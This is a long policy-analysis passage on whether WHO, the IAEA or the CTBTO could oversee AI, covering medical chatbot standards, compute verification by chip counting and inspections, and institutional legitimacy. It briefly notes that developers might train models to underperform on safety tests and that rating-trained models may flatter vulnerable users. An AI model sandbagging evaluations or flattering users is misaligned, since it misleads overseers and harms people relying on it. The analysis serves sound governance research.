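
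The usual controls on medical products work badly for general chatbots. Regulators mostly examine products sold for a medical purpose, and a chatbot's developer can say that its product isn't sold for one. Professional oversight doesn't help much either. *Harmonization of regulatory approaches, governance and standards for data, digital health* (2026), a statement led by the World Medical Association, calls for licensed professionals to keep final authority over clinical decisions, but someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain at midnight may have no professional to consult.

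WHO could publish a set of medical questions in many languages and a method for scoring the answers. National regulators could then require developers to reach a minimum score, or to have the chatbot send users with urgent symptoms to a doctor. The Assembly might even make such a standard binding, on the argument that a chatbot carries out a diagnostic procedure when it tells a user that their pain is probably heartburn. That argument is a stretch for a general product, although the use in question is medical.

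A standard for a model's answers would also keep WHO from getting involved in the rest of the model. The developer could meet the standard by retraining the model, adding a filter or having the model decline certain questions, and WHO would not need to know which. The standard would affect the training of general-purpose models only where a developer chose to comply by retraining.

### A model that helps design a pathogen

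The same technique fails when a user could do harm with a correct answer. A model that gives sound advice on designing a virus would pass a test of medical accuracy. The summary of the 2024 guidance lists drug design among the possible benefits of these models. It includes bias, privacy and cybersecurity among the risks at the development stage, but does not mention the design of pathogens.

WHO knows a great deal about dangerous diseases and could tell AI model testers which biological abilities would be most worrying. It could not publish this advice for everyone, as it usually does, because a list of the dangerous questions that a model answers well would be useful to an attacker.

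The best legal argument for WHO going beyond advice would rest on the Health Assembly's power to adopt regulations against the international spread of disease. A rule that governments must have models tested for whether they help users work with pathogens could count as such a regulation. But the International Health Regulations, adopted under the same power, deal with outbreaks and readiness for them, whereas a rule on testing models would apply to companies with no cases of disease. The developers' own governments could also opt out of it.

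If the tests found a problem, the remedy might be to remove certain biological data from training or restrict access to the model. Those decisions would affect researchers and customers who have nothing to do with disease control. WHO could supply the biological evidence, but a body with authority over the models would have to decide.

### A model that harms users' mental health

WHO's constitution counts mental well-being as part of health, so this harm falls within its purpose as clearly as wrong medical advice does. Its Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, has already taken a position on digital products in general. At a memorial in May 2026 for children whose deaths campaigners link to life online, he said the crisis in young people's mental health had several causes, including a lack of digital safety. He called for "rigorously enforced protections and design standards", according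 to OncoDaily's *25 Posts Not To Miss From WHA79*, but did not name AI.

WHO has no obvious power to set those design standards itself. The Assembly can regulate medicines and similar products, but a chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking for six hours is hard to classify as one. The harm may also come from how the model was trained. The 2024 guidance explains that developers often have people rank a model's responses, then train it to give the kind that people value most. A model trained this way may flatter a user who needs to be contradicted, and the developer could not correct this only for vulnerable users without knowing who they were.

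Proof would also be difficult because the people who rely most on a chatbot may have been unwell before they started using it. WHO could contribute most here. It maintains the international classification of diseases and can make binding rules on how diseases are named. The latest edition of the classification added gaming disorder. If research established a distinct condition linked to the use of AI, WHO could define it, and doctors in different countries would then count cases by the same definition. Governments could use the figures to justify their own design rules.

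## Whether IAEA safeguards methods and staff suit the auditing of AI compute

A treaty limiting AI compute would need inspectors who can enter data centres and check the hardware. IAEA inspectors do the nearest existing job, while WHO's staff can judge how a chatbot's advice affects patients. Whether IAEA inspectors could take on this work depends on technical fit, the overlap between what a body can measure and what a rule requires it to measure, which varies with the rule. Inspectors could check a government's report of its AI chips using a list of serial numbers. To check a limit on the size of training runs, they would need evidence of what the chips had computed, and to check a ban on models that can help design weapons, they would have to test the models.

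### Correct and complete

Safeguards resemble a financial audit. A government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check that the declaration is correct (everything listed exists as described) and complete (nothing is missing). Before 1991, inspectors in Iraq failed to detect that the country's declaration was incomplete.

Material accountancy is the main method for checking correctness. The operator of a plant measures what enters and leaves, takes stock at intervals, and sends the agency an itemised list. According to Krawec, the list gives each material's type, quantity, form and location, and any changes since the last report. Inspectors compare it with their own measurements and calculate the material unaccounted for:

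*opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

With perfect measurements and no theft, the result would be zero.

To judge whether a state has declared all its nuclear material and activities, the IAEA compares the state's reports with what inspectors collect on site and what it learns elsewhere, for example from scientific journals or other governments. It draws a conclusion about each state roughly once a year.

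The IAEA has a much better record of verifying declared nuclear material than of finding undeclared material and facilities. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, though Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to. He relied on published accounts, which would not include undiscovered diversions. He also examined the four states where the agency investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. It learned of the sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had exceptional powers from the Security Council. Almost all these cases come from states without an Additional Protocol in force, so they are weaker evidence about the newer powers that the protocol gives inspectors.

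An AI inspectorate at the IAEA would probably depend on intelligence agencies. Its staff could check declared chips, but they would need a government with spies and satellites to tell them about an undeclared data centre.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapted the IAEA's approach to computing on a large scale, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. A verifier would have to establish four things:

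1. The declared computing took place as described.
2. It complied with the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other computing on a large scale.
4. Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large collection of chips scattered over many places.

A government that wanted to cheat would fake whichever of these was easiest, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest part. Counting chips mainly helps to show that nobody has a hidden stock. Inspectors also need the count to work out how much computing the declared data centres could have done, and so whether any of it is unexplained.

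### Counting plutonium and counting chips

If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium from spent fuel each year and measures it with an error of 1 per cent, the error is 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as a significant quantity, roughly what a state would need for a bomb, so the error is ten times the loss that inspectors want to rule out. If the year's balance came out 40 kilograms short, the shortfall could be a real loss, enough for five bombs, or only a measurement error.

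The smallest loss the agency could reliably detect is much larger than 80 kilograms. If 80 kilograms is one standard deviation and the agency accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, it would have to ignore any shortfall below about 132 kilograms (1.645 × 80). A thief would have to take about 263 kilograms before the agency had a 95 per cent chance of noticing. Inspectors at a plant of this size therefore cannot rely on an annual balance. They need more frequent stocktaking, as well as seals and cameras where someone could remove material.

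Chips are easier to account for because they come in whole units. An inspector picks serial numbers at random from the declared list and checks that the operator can produce those chips. If 1 per cent of the listed chips are missing, each pick has a 99 per cent chance of finding a chip in place. The chance that 300 picks all do so is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent, so checking 300 chips gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The number of checks needed is almost the same whether the country has 100,000 chips or a million.

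| Share of listed chips missing | Number missing from a stock of 1 million | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | About 60 |
| 1% | 10,000 | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | About 3,000 |

One per cent of a million chips is 10,000, enough to do computing on the scale that could worry Baker and colleagues. An inspectorate would have to decide how many missing chips mattered and choose a sample large enough to detect that number. Even 3,000 checks would be manageable. At ten minutes each they would take 500 hours, or about a week for a dozen inspectors, plus travel between sites.

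The calculation assumes that inspectors can tell a real chip from a fake. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the scheme used dummy servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment already shipped to China. One of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection. If inspectors recognised only one dummy in three, they would need about 900 checks to match what 300 would achieve if they recognised every dummy.

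Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test that the equipment works, check the labels for signs of tampering, and verify the identity of the people who show them round. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that manufacturers often burn the serial number into the chip, where inspectors can read it digitally and physically. Inspectors could also take the selected chips to a neutral site to examine them, since most sit in servers that technicians can easily remove.

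An operator could evade inspectors by moving chips from room to room ahead of them, or by claiming to have shipped out the chips they asked to inspect. Baker's 2023 study suggests watching the exits during a visit and requiring data centres to keep chips for a minimum period before shipping them out. The IAEA already has comparable arrangements for nuclear material.

The hardest part would be compiling the list of chips. Millions of AI chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, know of no central effort to track them. American export records show how many chips companies have shipped to a customer over time, not how many are on its premises now. New chips would be much easier to register because they come from fewer than 20 factories. An inspectorate might begin with those and add older chips as owners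 reported them, but it could not call the list complete for years.

### What a correct count leaves out

Even a perfect count of the chips in a data centre would not show whether they had trained a new model, answered customers' questions or forecast the weather. Baker and colleagues call the step from locating a data centre to determining its use "a large leap", and material accountancy offers no direct help with it.

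Inspectors could apply the same kind of bookkeeping to computing time. Running 100,000 chips for 90 days provides 216 million chip-hours. The operator would declare how it used them, and the inspectors would look for a gap big enough to hide a forbidden training run. They would need to measure how hard the chips worked, for example from their power use, and such measurements have errors. An error of 5 per cent would be 10.8 million chip-hours, as much as 5,000 chips could supply in the same 90 days. That would count as large-scale computing under Baker and colleagues' definition, so inspectors would face the same problem as at the plutonium plant.

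The operator could also let inspectors re-run part of a declared job to see whether they get the same result. The inspectors would need the operator's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. They would also need a separate data centre that both sides trusted not to leak them, and no such data centre exists.

Scher and Thiergart describe a method that inspectors could use without seeing any code. The operator would arrange its chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still answer users' questions in text, but could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model with thousands of other chips. The inspectors would check the cables and networking equipment, then use cameras to make sure nobody changed them.

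Among the methods for limiting what chips do, this one probably suits IAEA inspectors best, because they would check a physical arrangement and return to see that it was intact. But it might prevent the operator from offering services that handle images or video. Developers might also find ways to train large models over slow connections, and the inspectorate would need computer scientists to warn it if that happened.

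### Which methods are ready

Krawec's study examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme, looking for an AI counterpart to each. She judges them by four tests: how hard the technology would be, whether one organisation could act alone or would need international cooperation, who would be willing to do it, and how soon they could start. She discusses three of the tools at length:

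- **An open-source database (high feasibility).** The IAEA's system searches news reports, journals, company announcements and social media, updates itself twice a day and labels each item by country and facility. Analysts then correct the labels and discard what is irrelevant. Independent researchers could build a version for AI without anyone's consent.
- **Voluntary reporting (medium).** States can tell the agency more than they have to, for instance about exports of uranium concentrate. AI developers already publish documents on their models' abilities and risks, and could add incident reports or the results of outside audits. They could also stop whenever they liked.
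- **Hardware inventories (low).** Data centre operators would list their chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment in confidence, but no central body can yet demand this.

The ratings show how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how much it would prove. The database would be the easiest to set up, but Baker and colleagues regard open-source information as a supplement because a determined state could keep a data centre out of the news. *Too much information, too little IAEA*, from the University of Duisburg-Essen, describes a related problem in nuclear monitoring, where analysts struggle to separate useful information from noise. An inventory is harder to introduce, but without one inspectors would have no list from which to choose their 300 chips.

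Scher and Thiergart rate a register of chips as highly feasible within a year, assuming that the leading powers want an agreement badly enough to open their data centres. Krawec seems to disagree, but is asking what people could do without that commitment. The obstacle is therefore political and legal.

The table combines estimates from Scher and Thiergart (counted from November 2024), Baker and colleagues, and Avellar and Grunewald.

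| Method | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Register and physical count of chips | How many chips there are, and where | Under a year |
| Interviews and whistleblower schemes | Any violation that staff know about | Nearly ready, but nobody knows how reliable |
| Joint monitoring of data centre gates | Whether chips leave or enter unreported | Under two years |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the groups cannot train a large model together | Small changes to existing equipment |
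| Locating chips by how fast they answer a signal | Roughly where each chip is | About a year, or two to four, depending on the study |
| A secure processor sealed in a box with the chip | What the chip is doing | One to two years to develop, then about a year to make and install |
| Re-running samples of declared work | That the work took place as described | Needs research and a trusted data centre |
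| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Needs research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Security features built into the chips | A full record of the chips' use | Needs research; owners may have to replace existing chips |

Most of the auditing methods that are ready to use involve visiting sites, checking equipment and talking to staff, which is the work closest to the IAEA's. Most methods that would reveal what chips compute still need research. Scher and Thiergart say that physical access can often make up for missing technology. That would favour an experienced inspectorate, but only if governments agree to let the inspectors in.

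The studies disagree about locating chips remotely because they assume different opponents. The farther a chip is from a server, the longer its reply to the server's signal takes, so timing its replies to several servers shows roughly where it is. Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling more expensive, and a check that a sophisticated government could defeat would still help. Scher and Thiergart worry about a state that could spend billions of dollars and extract the secret key that identifies a chip. A treaty between the United States and China would have to withstand that kind of opponent. In August 2026, when Avellar and Grunewald first published their report, export control enforcers were not yet using the method.

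Interviews and whistleblowers deserve more attention than they usually get in comparisons with the IAEA. Baker and colleagues note that three leading models each listed between 287 and 1,254 contributors. A company or government that broke the rules on that scale would have to trust many people to keep quiet. But they also point out that a violator could confine the secret to a small, carefully watched group, and that fewer people will know enough to report anything as AI takes over more of the engineering.

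### What inspectors know and would have to learn

IAEA inspectors would bring skills that an AI company's auditors are unlikely to have. They are used to working in countries whose governments may not want them there. They know how to ask for access, record a refusal and raise an inconsistency with the state without accusing it prematurely. Under managed access, they also inspect sites where they are not allowed to examine some equipment closely.

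Seals would save inspectors a great deal of time. After counting the chips in a server room that the operator rarely needed to enter, they could seal the room and check the seal on their next visit instead of counting again. They could also seal networking equipment whose connections an agreement limited. But data centres constantly replace faulty parts, so the operator would need a procedure for opening a sealed rack and accounting for every chip removed.

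The IAEA has experience keeping declarations confidential and drawing conclusions from incomplete evidence. If a company reported 20,000 chips but its power contract and import records suggested 60,000, safeguards analysts would recognise the discrepancy and know how to investigate it, although they would need specialists to tell them how much power a given chip uses.

IAEA inspectors would lack most of the knowledge needed to do more than count chips. The agency would need people who could recognise when a chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, had been altered. It would also need people who could judge whether a power reading fitted the declared work, or whether a company had designed its code to mislead a re-run. Model evaluation, the testing of what an AI system can do, is a separate profession. Baker and colleagues consider computer security experience especially useful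 for developing verification methods. Several security experts told them that the problem differs from their usual work, because a government might enlist chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users in the same deception.

The IAEA's work with AI so far has given its staff experience in using AI, but it doesn't teach them to audit a company's training run. In January 2025 its safeguards department held a three-day workshop in Vienna on how it could use AI in its own processes, described in the IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*. According to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, a record from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, the agency already uses machine learning to search satellite images and publications for signs that a state's declaration is incomplete. Analysts who do this learn to distrust a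 plausible answer from a model, and the record warns of fake information and manipulated satellite images.

Governments could lend the IAEA the specialists it lacks. The agency's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* lists safeguards support programmes from 23 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and from the European Commission. The IAEA could seek similar help with chips, though the most knowledgeable experts would come from the countries with the most to hide. Nuclear safeguards have the same problem, but the states with the most advanced weapons programmes are largely exempt from inspection, whereas an AI agreement would require inspecting their companies.

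The IAEA's nuclear inspectors would also have too little time to take on AI audits. They spent about 14,000 days in the field in 2025, or about ten for each place they visited. If an AI agreement covered 200 data centres, and four inspectors spent three days at each of them every quarter, the visits would take 9,600 days a year. That is more than two-thirds of the 2025 total, not counting the time needed to analyse the results.

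Dividing the work between institutions would be more realistic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that a layered set of institutions is more likely to succeed than a single one. IAEA staff might train inspectors in access, seals and record-keeping, or carry out counts if the agency's members gave them the power, while another body dealt with code and models. The two bodies would have to share information closely, since a count that looked normal could be the only clue that something was wrong with the declared work.

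### The objection that AI is intangible

Afina and Lewis's objection that AI is mostly software is strongest for trained models. A company can copy one to another country without moving any chips, so a chip count at the original data centre would not change.

The compute needed to train a frontier model is physical and concentrated, as the UN's scientific advisers point out, so inspectors could check the capacity to train such models even though the product is software. In this respect the objection confuses what a treaty is meant to control with the evidence inspectors would use to control it. Nuclear safeguards also rely on indirect evidence, such as a factory that makes rotor tubes for centrifuges.

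AI chips leave no trace comparable to the uranium particles that inspectors found in Iran. A chip that has trained a forbidden model looks like any other chip unless it was designed to keep a record. Hidden stocks of chips would also be hard to find. Scher and Thiergart warn that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres and may confuse them with other industrial buildings, so they would track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret sites.

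The physical evidence will also become less useful if developers need fewer chips to build equally capable models, or learn to spread training over many small sites. Baker and colleagues accept that no limit on compute could last for ever, and see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced models and give governments time to prepare for what those models can do. The approach hardly works for small systems. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds workable ways to check international agreements on AI, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons. Counting chips in data centres would not reveal what a drone's onboard processor does.

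*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* sorts ten methods by the access they need. Outsiders can use some with little or no permission, others require a government to approve a visit, and the rest depend on rules about hardware. The IAEA's particular strength is in the second group. Individual states control the satellites and spies used in the first, and the agency has no part in designing the chips involved in the third.

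### Whether inspectors must match the model

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that verifying what an AI system can do requires an inspector as capable as the system, whereas an IAEA inspector can count centrifuges without being as capable as the engineers who built them. On this view, an "IAEA for AI" would copy the agency's form without the measurements that make its findings credible.

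The distinction holds for a rule about capabilities, but less strictly than the paper suggests, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A tester can ask a model to find a flaw that the tester has deliberately put in a program, and needs to know only where the flaw is. Failures are harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, the tester may have asked badly, or the developer may have trained the model to do poorly on tests. A weaker examiner may be unable to tell which. For a safety rule, failures matter more than successes, because a failed test would allow the developer to release the model.

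A treaty could also ask inspectors to confirm that the model a company put into service is the one that passed the test, which requires no such ability. Scher and Thiergart, who treat this as a separate problem, would run the tests in a protected part of a chip, where neither side could see the other's secrets, and compare the code and weights with those in use. IAEA inspectors would recognise the aim, since they also have to show that the sample a laboratory analysed is the one that came from the plant. But they would need new technical means, and existing chips might not be secure enough against a determined government.

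AI systems might make better auditors. Baker and colleagues compare tests written entirely in advance, human auditors and AI auditors. Tests written in advance expose the fewest secrets, but their designers must foresee every trick. Human auditors can follow up on a suspicious result, but they remember what they learn. An AI auditor could also follow up, and the parties could then erase its memory. They would first have to agree on whose system to use, and neither the United States nor China would readily accept one that the other had trained.

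Miles Brundage, one of Baker's co-authors, is hopeful that auditors will improve along with the systems they examine, but in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* he raises a problem that better auditors may not solve. Nuclear experts worry about how long a state would need to make enough material for a bomb once it decided to cheat. Brundage thinks nobody yet knows the equivalent time for AI, which could be months or conceivably hours, minutes or even seconds. If it were hours, inspectors who came every quarter would arrive too late however skilled they were, and only equipment that stayed in the data centre could raise the alarm in time.

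## Membership, political standing and legitimacy

A government will let foreign inspectors leave monitoring equipment in its data centres only if it accepts the authority of the body that sent them. A body has legitimacy when those it affects agree that it has the right to act. Legitimacy differs from legality, because IAEA members could lawfully amend the Statute to cover AI and Washington could still treat the agency's findings about American companies as worthless.

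Legitimacy usually comes from fair procedure, where those affected have a say and the body keeps to its own rules, and from good results, where the body does something useful competently. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf called these input and output legitimacy. An AI agency would have no results at first, so its early support would depend on its procedures. An existing body could also hope that its reputation in nuclear or health work would carry over.

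For frontier AI, some states' acceptance matters much more than others'. The leading developers are in the United States and China, and Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips.

### Who belongs to what

| | IAEA | CTBTO | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 181, with a 182nd approved | 188 signatories, of which 179 have ratified | 194, counting the United States |
| United States | Member | Signed, not ratified | Says it left in January 2026; WHO has not accepted this |
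| China | Member | Signed, not ratified | Member |
| Taiwan | Outside, but under safeguards | Outside | Outside |
| Voting | One vote each in the General Conference; the 35-seat Board mostly decides by simple majority | Consensus where possible, otherwise two-thirds on matters of substance | One vote each; two-thirds on important questions |
| Money | €708.2 million in revenue in 2025 | $139.3 million budget for 2025 | $4.2 billion base budget for 2026–27 |
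| Staff | About 2,500 | 340 | 8,569 in 2025, and falling |
| Recent cuts | Revenue down from €724.1 million in 2024 | Budget frozen in cash terms for 2026 and 2027 | Base budget down by about a fifth, staff by about a quarter |

The United States and China both belong to the IAEA and to the CTBTO's Preparatory Commission, but neither has ratified the test-ban treaty. The IAEA is the only one of the three organizations whose founding treaty binds both countries without dispute. WHO has by far the largest budget, about $2.1 billion a year, roughly fifteen times the CTBTO's.

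### Nine missing ratifications

The CTBTO has the weakest formal standing, because its treaty still lacks ratification by nine of the 44 states that must ratify it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026), a history by an international physicians' campaign, reports that President Vladimir Putin justified the withdrawal as a response to America's failure to ratify, and said Russia would not test unless the United States tested first.

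India's absence from the CTBT goes back to a dispute over procedure. Negotiators worked in the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus, and India blocked consensus in August 1996. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty still could not enter into force without India's ratification, so India could block it despite being outvoted. An AI agreement that required ratification by named states would carry the same risk.

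Other holdouts' reasons have little to do with monitoring stations. *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs* (Bjertén, 2025) describes a September 2025 conference at which Egypt linked ratification to progress on disarmament and to universal membership of the NPT. Israel wanted better verification in the Middle East first and accused Iran of obstructing the Preparatory Commission's work. Iran answered that Israel's warheads were the main obstacle to a region free of nuclear weapons. If signatories gave the CTBTO work on AI, the same delegations would argue about that work too.

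The treaty's purpose is also less secure than it was. On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would test nuclear weapons again, and later claimed that other countries were testing constantly. The head of the American strategic forces said a week afterwards that neither China nor Russia was conducting nuclear tests. No country has set off a nuclear test explosion since North Korea in 2017, but the Peace and Health Blog reports construction at Chinese, Russian and American test sites during the past three years.

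The United States still supports much of the CTBTO's technical work. It has donated monitoring software, on which the CTBTO is basing its new processing system, and has made in-kind contributions to detecting radioactive gases. Governments can thus value an organisation's results while refusing the rules it was built to verify. For AI, this would favour a body that supplies data or tests models over one that judges compliance.

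### WHO without the United States

Trump gave notice on his first day back in office in January 2025 that the United States would leave WHO, and officials blamed WHO's handling of COVID-19. The UN keeps the official record of WHO's membership, and its notice, *United States of America* (United Nations, 2025), gives 22 January 2026 as the effective date. The US government declared the withdrawal complete that day. A senior health official said it had no plans to rejoin or even to attend as an observer, according to a Reuters report in Prothom Alo, *US withdraws from the World Health Organization*.

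It is legally unclear whether the United States has left the WHO. The WHO Constitution has no withdrawal clause, but when the country joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided it paid what it owed for the current fiscal year. The United States has not paid its dues for 2024 or 2025. An American official disputes that payment is a condition of leaving.

WHO's members have avoided saying outright whether the United States and Argentina have left the organization. In May 2026 a committee of the Health Assembly agreed without debate to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if about $280 million remained unpaid, as Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* reported. Only members have votes, so the decision treats the United States as a member. Argentina had also announced its departure, without having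 reserved a right to leave. The Assembly took note of Argentina's notice and decided that "no further action at this stage is desirable", according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*.

The ambiguity could make it easier for the United States to return. When seven Soviet-bloc countries tried to leave in 1949 and 1950, WHO called them inactive members. When they returned a few years later, they paid only a fraction of their arrears and did not have to join again. A future American government could do the same. Until then, if the Assembly adopted binding standards for AI in medicine, Washington could say that they did not apply to it, without using the opt-out procedure.

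The financial damage has been severe. The United States had provided about 18 per cent of WHO's funding. Members cut the 2026–27 base budget from a planned $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. Fletcher (2025), in *WHO Cutting Up to 25% of Staff by June 2026*, estimated that WHO would lose 2,371 of its 9,457 staff by mid-2026. In January, Tedros gave similar figures of 1,241 posts abolished and 1,162 people leaving through retirement or in other ways.

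China has become the largest payer of WHO membership dues, but its voluntary donations remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). Voluntary money matters more to WHO than dues, and donors usually decide what it is for. Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap* reports that only 8 per cent of the $2.5 billion in pledges supporting the programme budget was flexible, or tied to no more than a broad theme.

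Tedros wants dues to cover half the budget so that WHO is "no longer a contractor to the biggest donors" (Free Malaysia Today, *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset*, 2026). Relying on donors is a problem of legitimacy as well as money, because the Assembly can give every state an equal vote on the programme, but donors decide which parts of it happen. If an AI company's home government paid for WHO's work on AI, poorer members would have reason to ask whether the advice they were getting was independent.

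### The IAEA's two largest payers

The United States and China together account for 45 per cent of the IAEA's annual budget, according to APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a September 2026 column by two former Australian officials. They have two of the 181 votes in the General Conference. Both increasingly pay late. In June 2026 Director General Grossi warned that the agency could not meet its legal obligations unless it soon received significant payments.

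The columnists say the delays "amount to bullying behaviour". That may overstate the intent, because both countries are behind elsewhere too. In 2026 the United States owed the UN itself $2.04 billion and China owed $429 million, according to a United Nations press summary. Whatever the intent, the effect on the agency is the same. Members' unpaid dues to it came to €124.2 million, nearly a third of what they owed for 2025, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. A member more than two years in arrears loses its vote. That rule has so far prevented longer defaults, but it does not prevent payments from arriving eleven months late.

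Under these conditions the two countries do not need a veto over AI work, because if a majority voted to send inspectors into their data centres, either could delay its payments until the agency ran short of cash for nuclear inspections as well.

### The least inspected states

The countries that lead in AI also have the least experience of IAEA inspections on their own soil. The NPT's duty to accept safeguards does not cover the five states that the treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Each of these has instead concluded a voluntary-offer agreement, which works as follows:

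1. The state gives the IAEA a list of civilian facilities that inspectors may visit. It leaves out anything it considers important to national security.
2. The agency chooses a few facilities from the list, or none.
3. Inspectors apply the usual accounting methods at the chosen sites.
4. The state can take a facility off the list, or withdraw material from it, under the terms of the agreement.

For the United States and China, both of which make nuclear weapons, the IAEA's yearly conclusion covers only the material in the facilities chosen for safeguards. For a country with comprehensive safeguards and an Additional Protocol, the agency can conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

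The five nuclear-weapon states' offers to accept inspections responded to a complaint about fairness. During the NPT negotiations, West Germany, Japan and others feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose commercial secrets while American competitors escaped them. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian facilities to inspection too, and Britain made a similar offer. China's agreement took effect in 1989. The offers reassured the industries of other countries, but they were never meant to show whether the five states were building bombs.

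The IAEA has good reason to inspect little in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows them to have weapons, so inspecting a reactor in Ohio would do little to verify compliance. An AI agreement would need inspectors most in the United States and China, but under a voluntary offer each government would decide which data centres to list, and a secret training run would take place in one it left out.

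Voluntary offers have still helped the IAEA develop its inspection methods. China opened a Russian-supplied enrichment plant to inspectors, and the agency worked out there how to apply safeguards to Russian centrifuges. An AI body could similarly learn to count chips at a few sites that two rival governments had volunteered. It would have to state plainly that its findings covered only those sites.

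Washington and Moscow checked each other's nuclear weapons directly, without the IAEA. Wasil and colleagues describe how the START treaties let each side send its own inspectors and settle complaints in a joint commission that worked by consensus. Under the first treaty, inspectors from one country kept a permanent watch at certain missile plants in the other. The arrangement did not need other countries' approval, but it depended on relations between the two governments. Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended the last treaty, New START, six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States and China may also prefer to inspect each other's data centres directly, but those inspections could break down in the same way, and other countries would see none of the evidence.

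### Taiwan

Taiwan belongs to none of the three bodies, because the UN and most governments recognise Beijing as the only government of China. The IAEA still applies safeguards there under an unusual arrangement.

Taiwan's government, which calls itself the Republic of China, was a member of the IAEA until 1971. It concluded two safeguards agreements with the agency: one from 1969 that covered a research reactor, and one that also included the United States as a supplier of nuclear material and took effect on 6 December 1971. Days later the Board recognised Beijing as the representative of China, and Taiwan lost its membership, but the agreements stayed in use. The Board decided that the agency's relations with the authorities in Taiwan would be non-governmental, and inspectors have worked on that basis since. The authorities have also accepted the measures in the Additional Protocol. Each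 year the agency publishes a conclusion on the nuclear material in "Taiwan, China", separately from its conclusions on states.

Three circumstances allowed the IAEA to keep inspecting Taiwan after it lost its seat. The inspection agreements already existed, so nobody had to negotiate with a government that most members no longer recognised. The United States had enough influence to keep Taiwan cooperating, and in 1988 it made Taiwan shut down the research reactor after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence of secret weapons research. Beijing could accept inspections that kept nuclear weapons out of Taiwan, as long as the name used for Taiwan conceded nothing on sovereignty.

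Of the three, only American influence would help with chips. No AI agreement exists to carry over. Beijing's interests would also be mixed. A register of chips leaving Taiwanese factories would show it how many chips American companies received, but would help Washington catch chips smuggled to Chinese buyers. Taiwan would be unlikely to admit mainland Chinese inspectors to its most valuable factories. The IAEA lets governments refuse individual inspectors, and an AI body would need the same rule.

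Taiwan's absence would be a serious gap, since the most practical way to build a chip register is to start at the factory. The inspecting body could get around this by signing a contract with the chipmakers as companies, which would avoid the question of Taiwan's political status. Governments that supply the chipmakers with equipment, or buy their chips, could make the contract a condition of trade, but the inspecting body would then depend on those governments to uphold it. The nuclear arrangement suggests that states can tolerate a legal fiction for decades when all of them want the information, but not that they could agree on a new one quickly.

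### Do states prefer a body they know?

The case for using an existing body assumes that states accept expanding it more readily than creating a new one. The fairest test is to look at what states did when an existing body was available for a task.

| Task | Existing candidate | What states chose | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the NPT, 1968 | IAEA | The IAEA | Its Statute already provided for safeguards |
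| Checking the chemical weapons ban, 1993 | IAEA, as an experienced inspectorate | A new body, the OPCW | Different materials, industry and expertise |
| Monitoring the test ban, 1996 | IAEA | A new body, the CTBTO | Its own membership, voting rules and network |
| Coordinating work on AIDS, from 1996 | WHO | A joint UN programme, UNAIDS | Donors' dissatisfaction; a problem that went beyond health services |
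| Paying for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria programmes, 2002 | WHO and the World Bank | A new Global Fund | Donors wanted a separate board, with seats for charities and companies |
| Promoting renewable energy, 2009 | International Energy Agency | A new body, IRENA | The older agency admitted only rich countries, and critics thought it favoured fossil fuels and nuclear power |

The list is not a random sample, and it omits the many small tasks that existing bodies absorbed without anybody proposing an alternative. It still shows that the premise is not a general rule. The NPT greatly expanded a task the IAEA already had, but in the other cases states wanted different members, different experts or different people in charge of the money. The AIDS case fits the premise least, because the disease was clearly within WHO's field and WHO was already running a programme on it.

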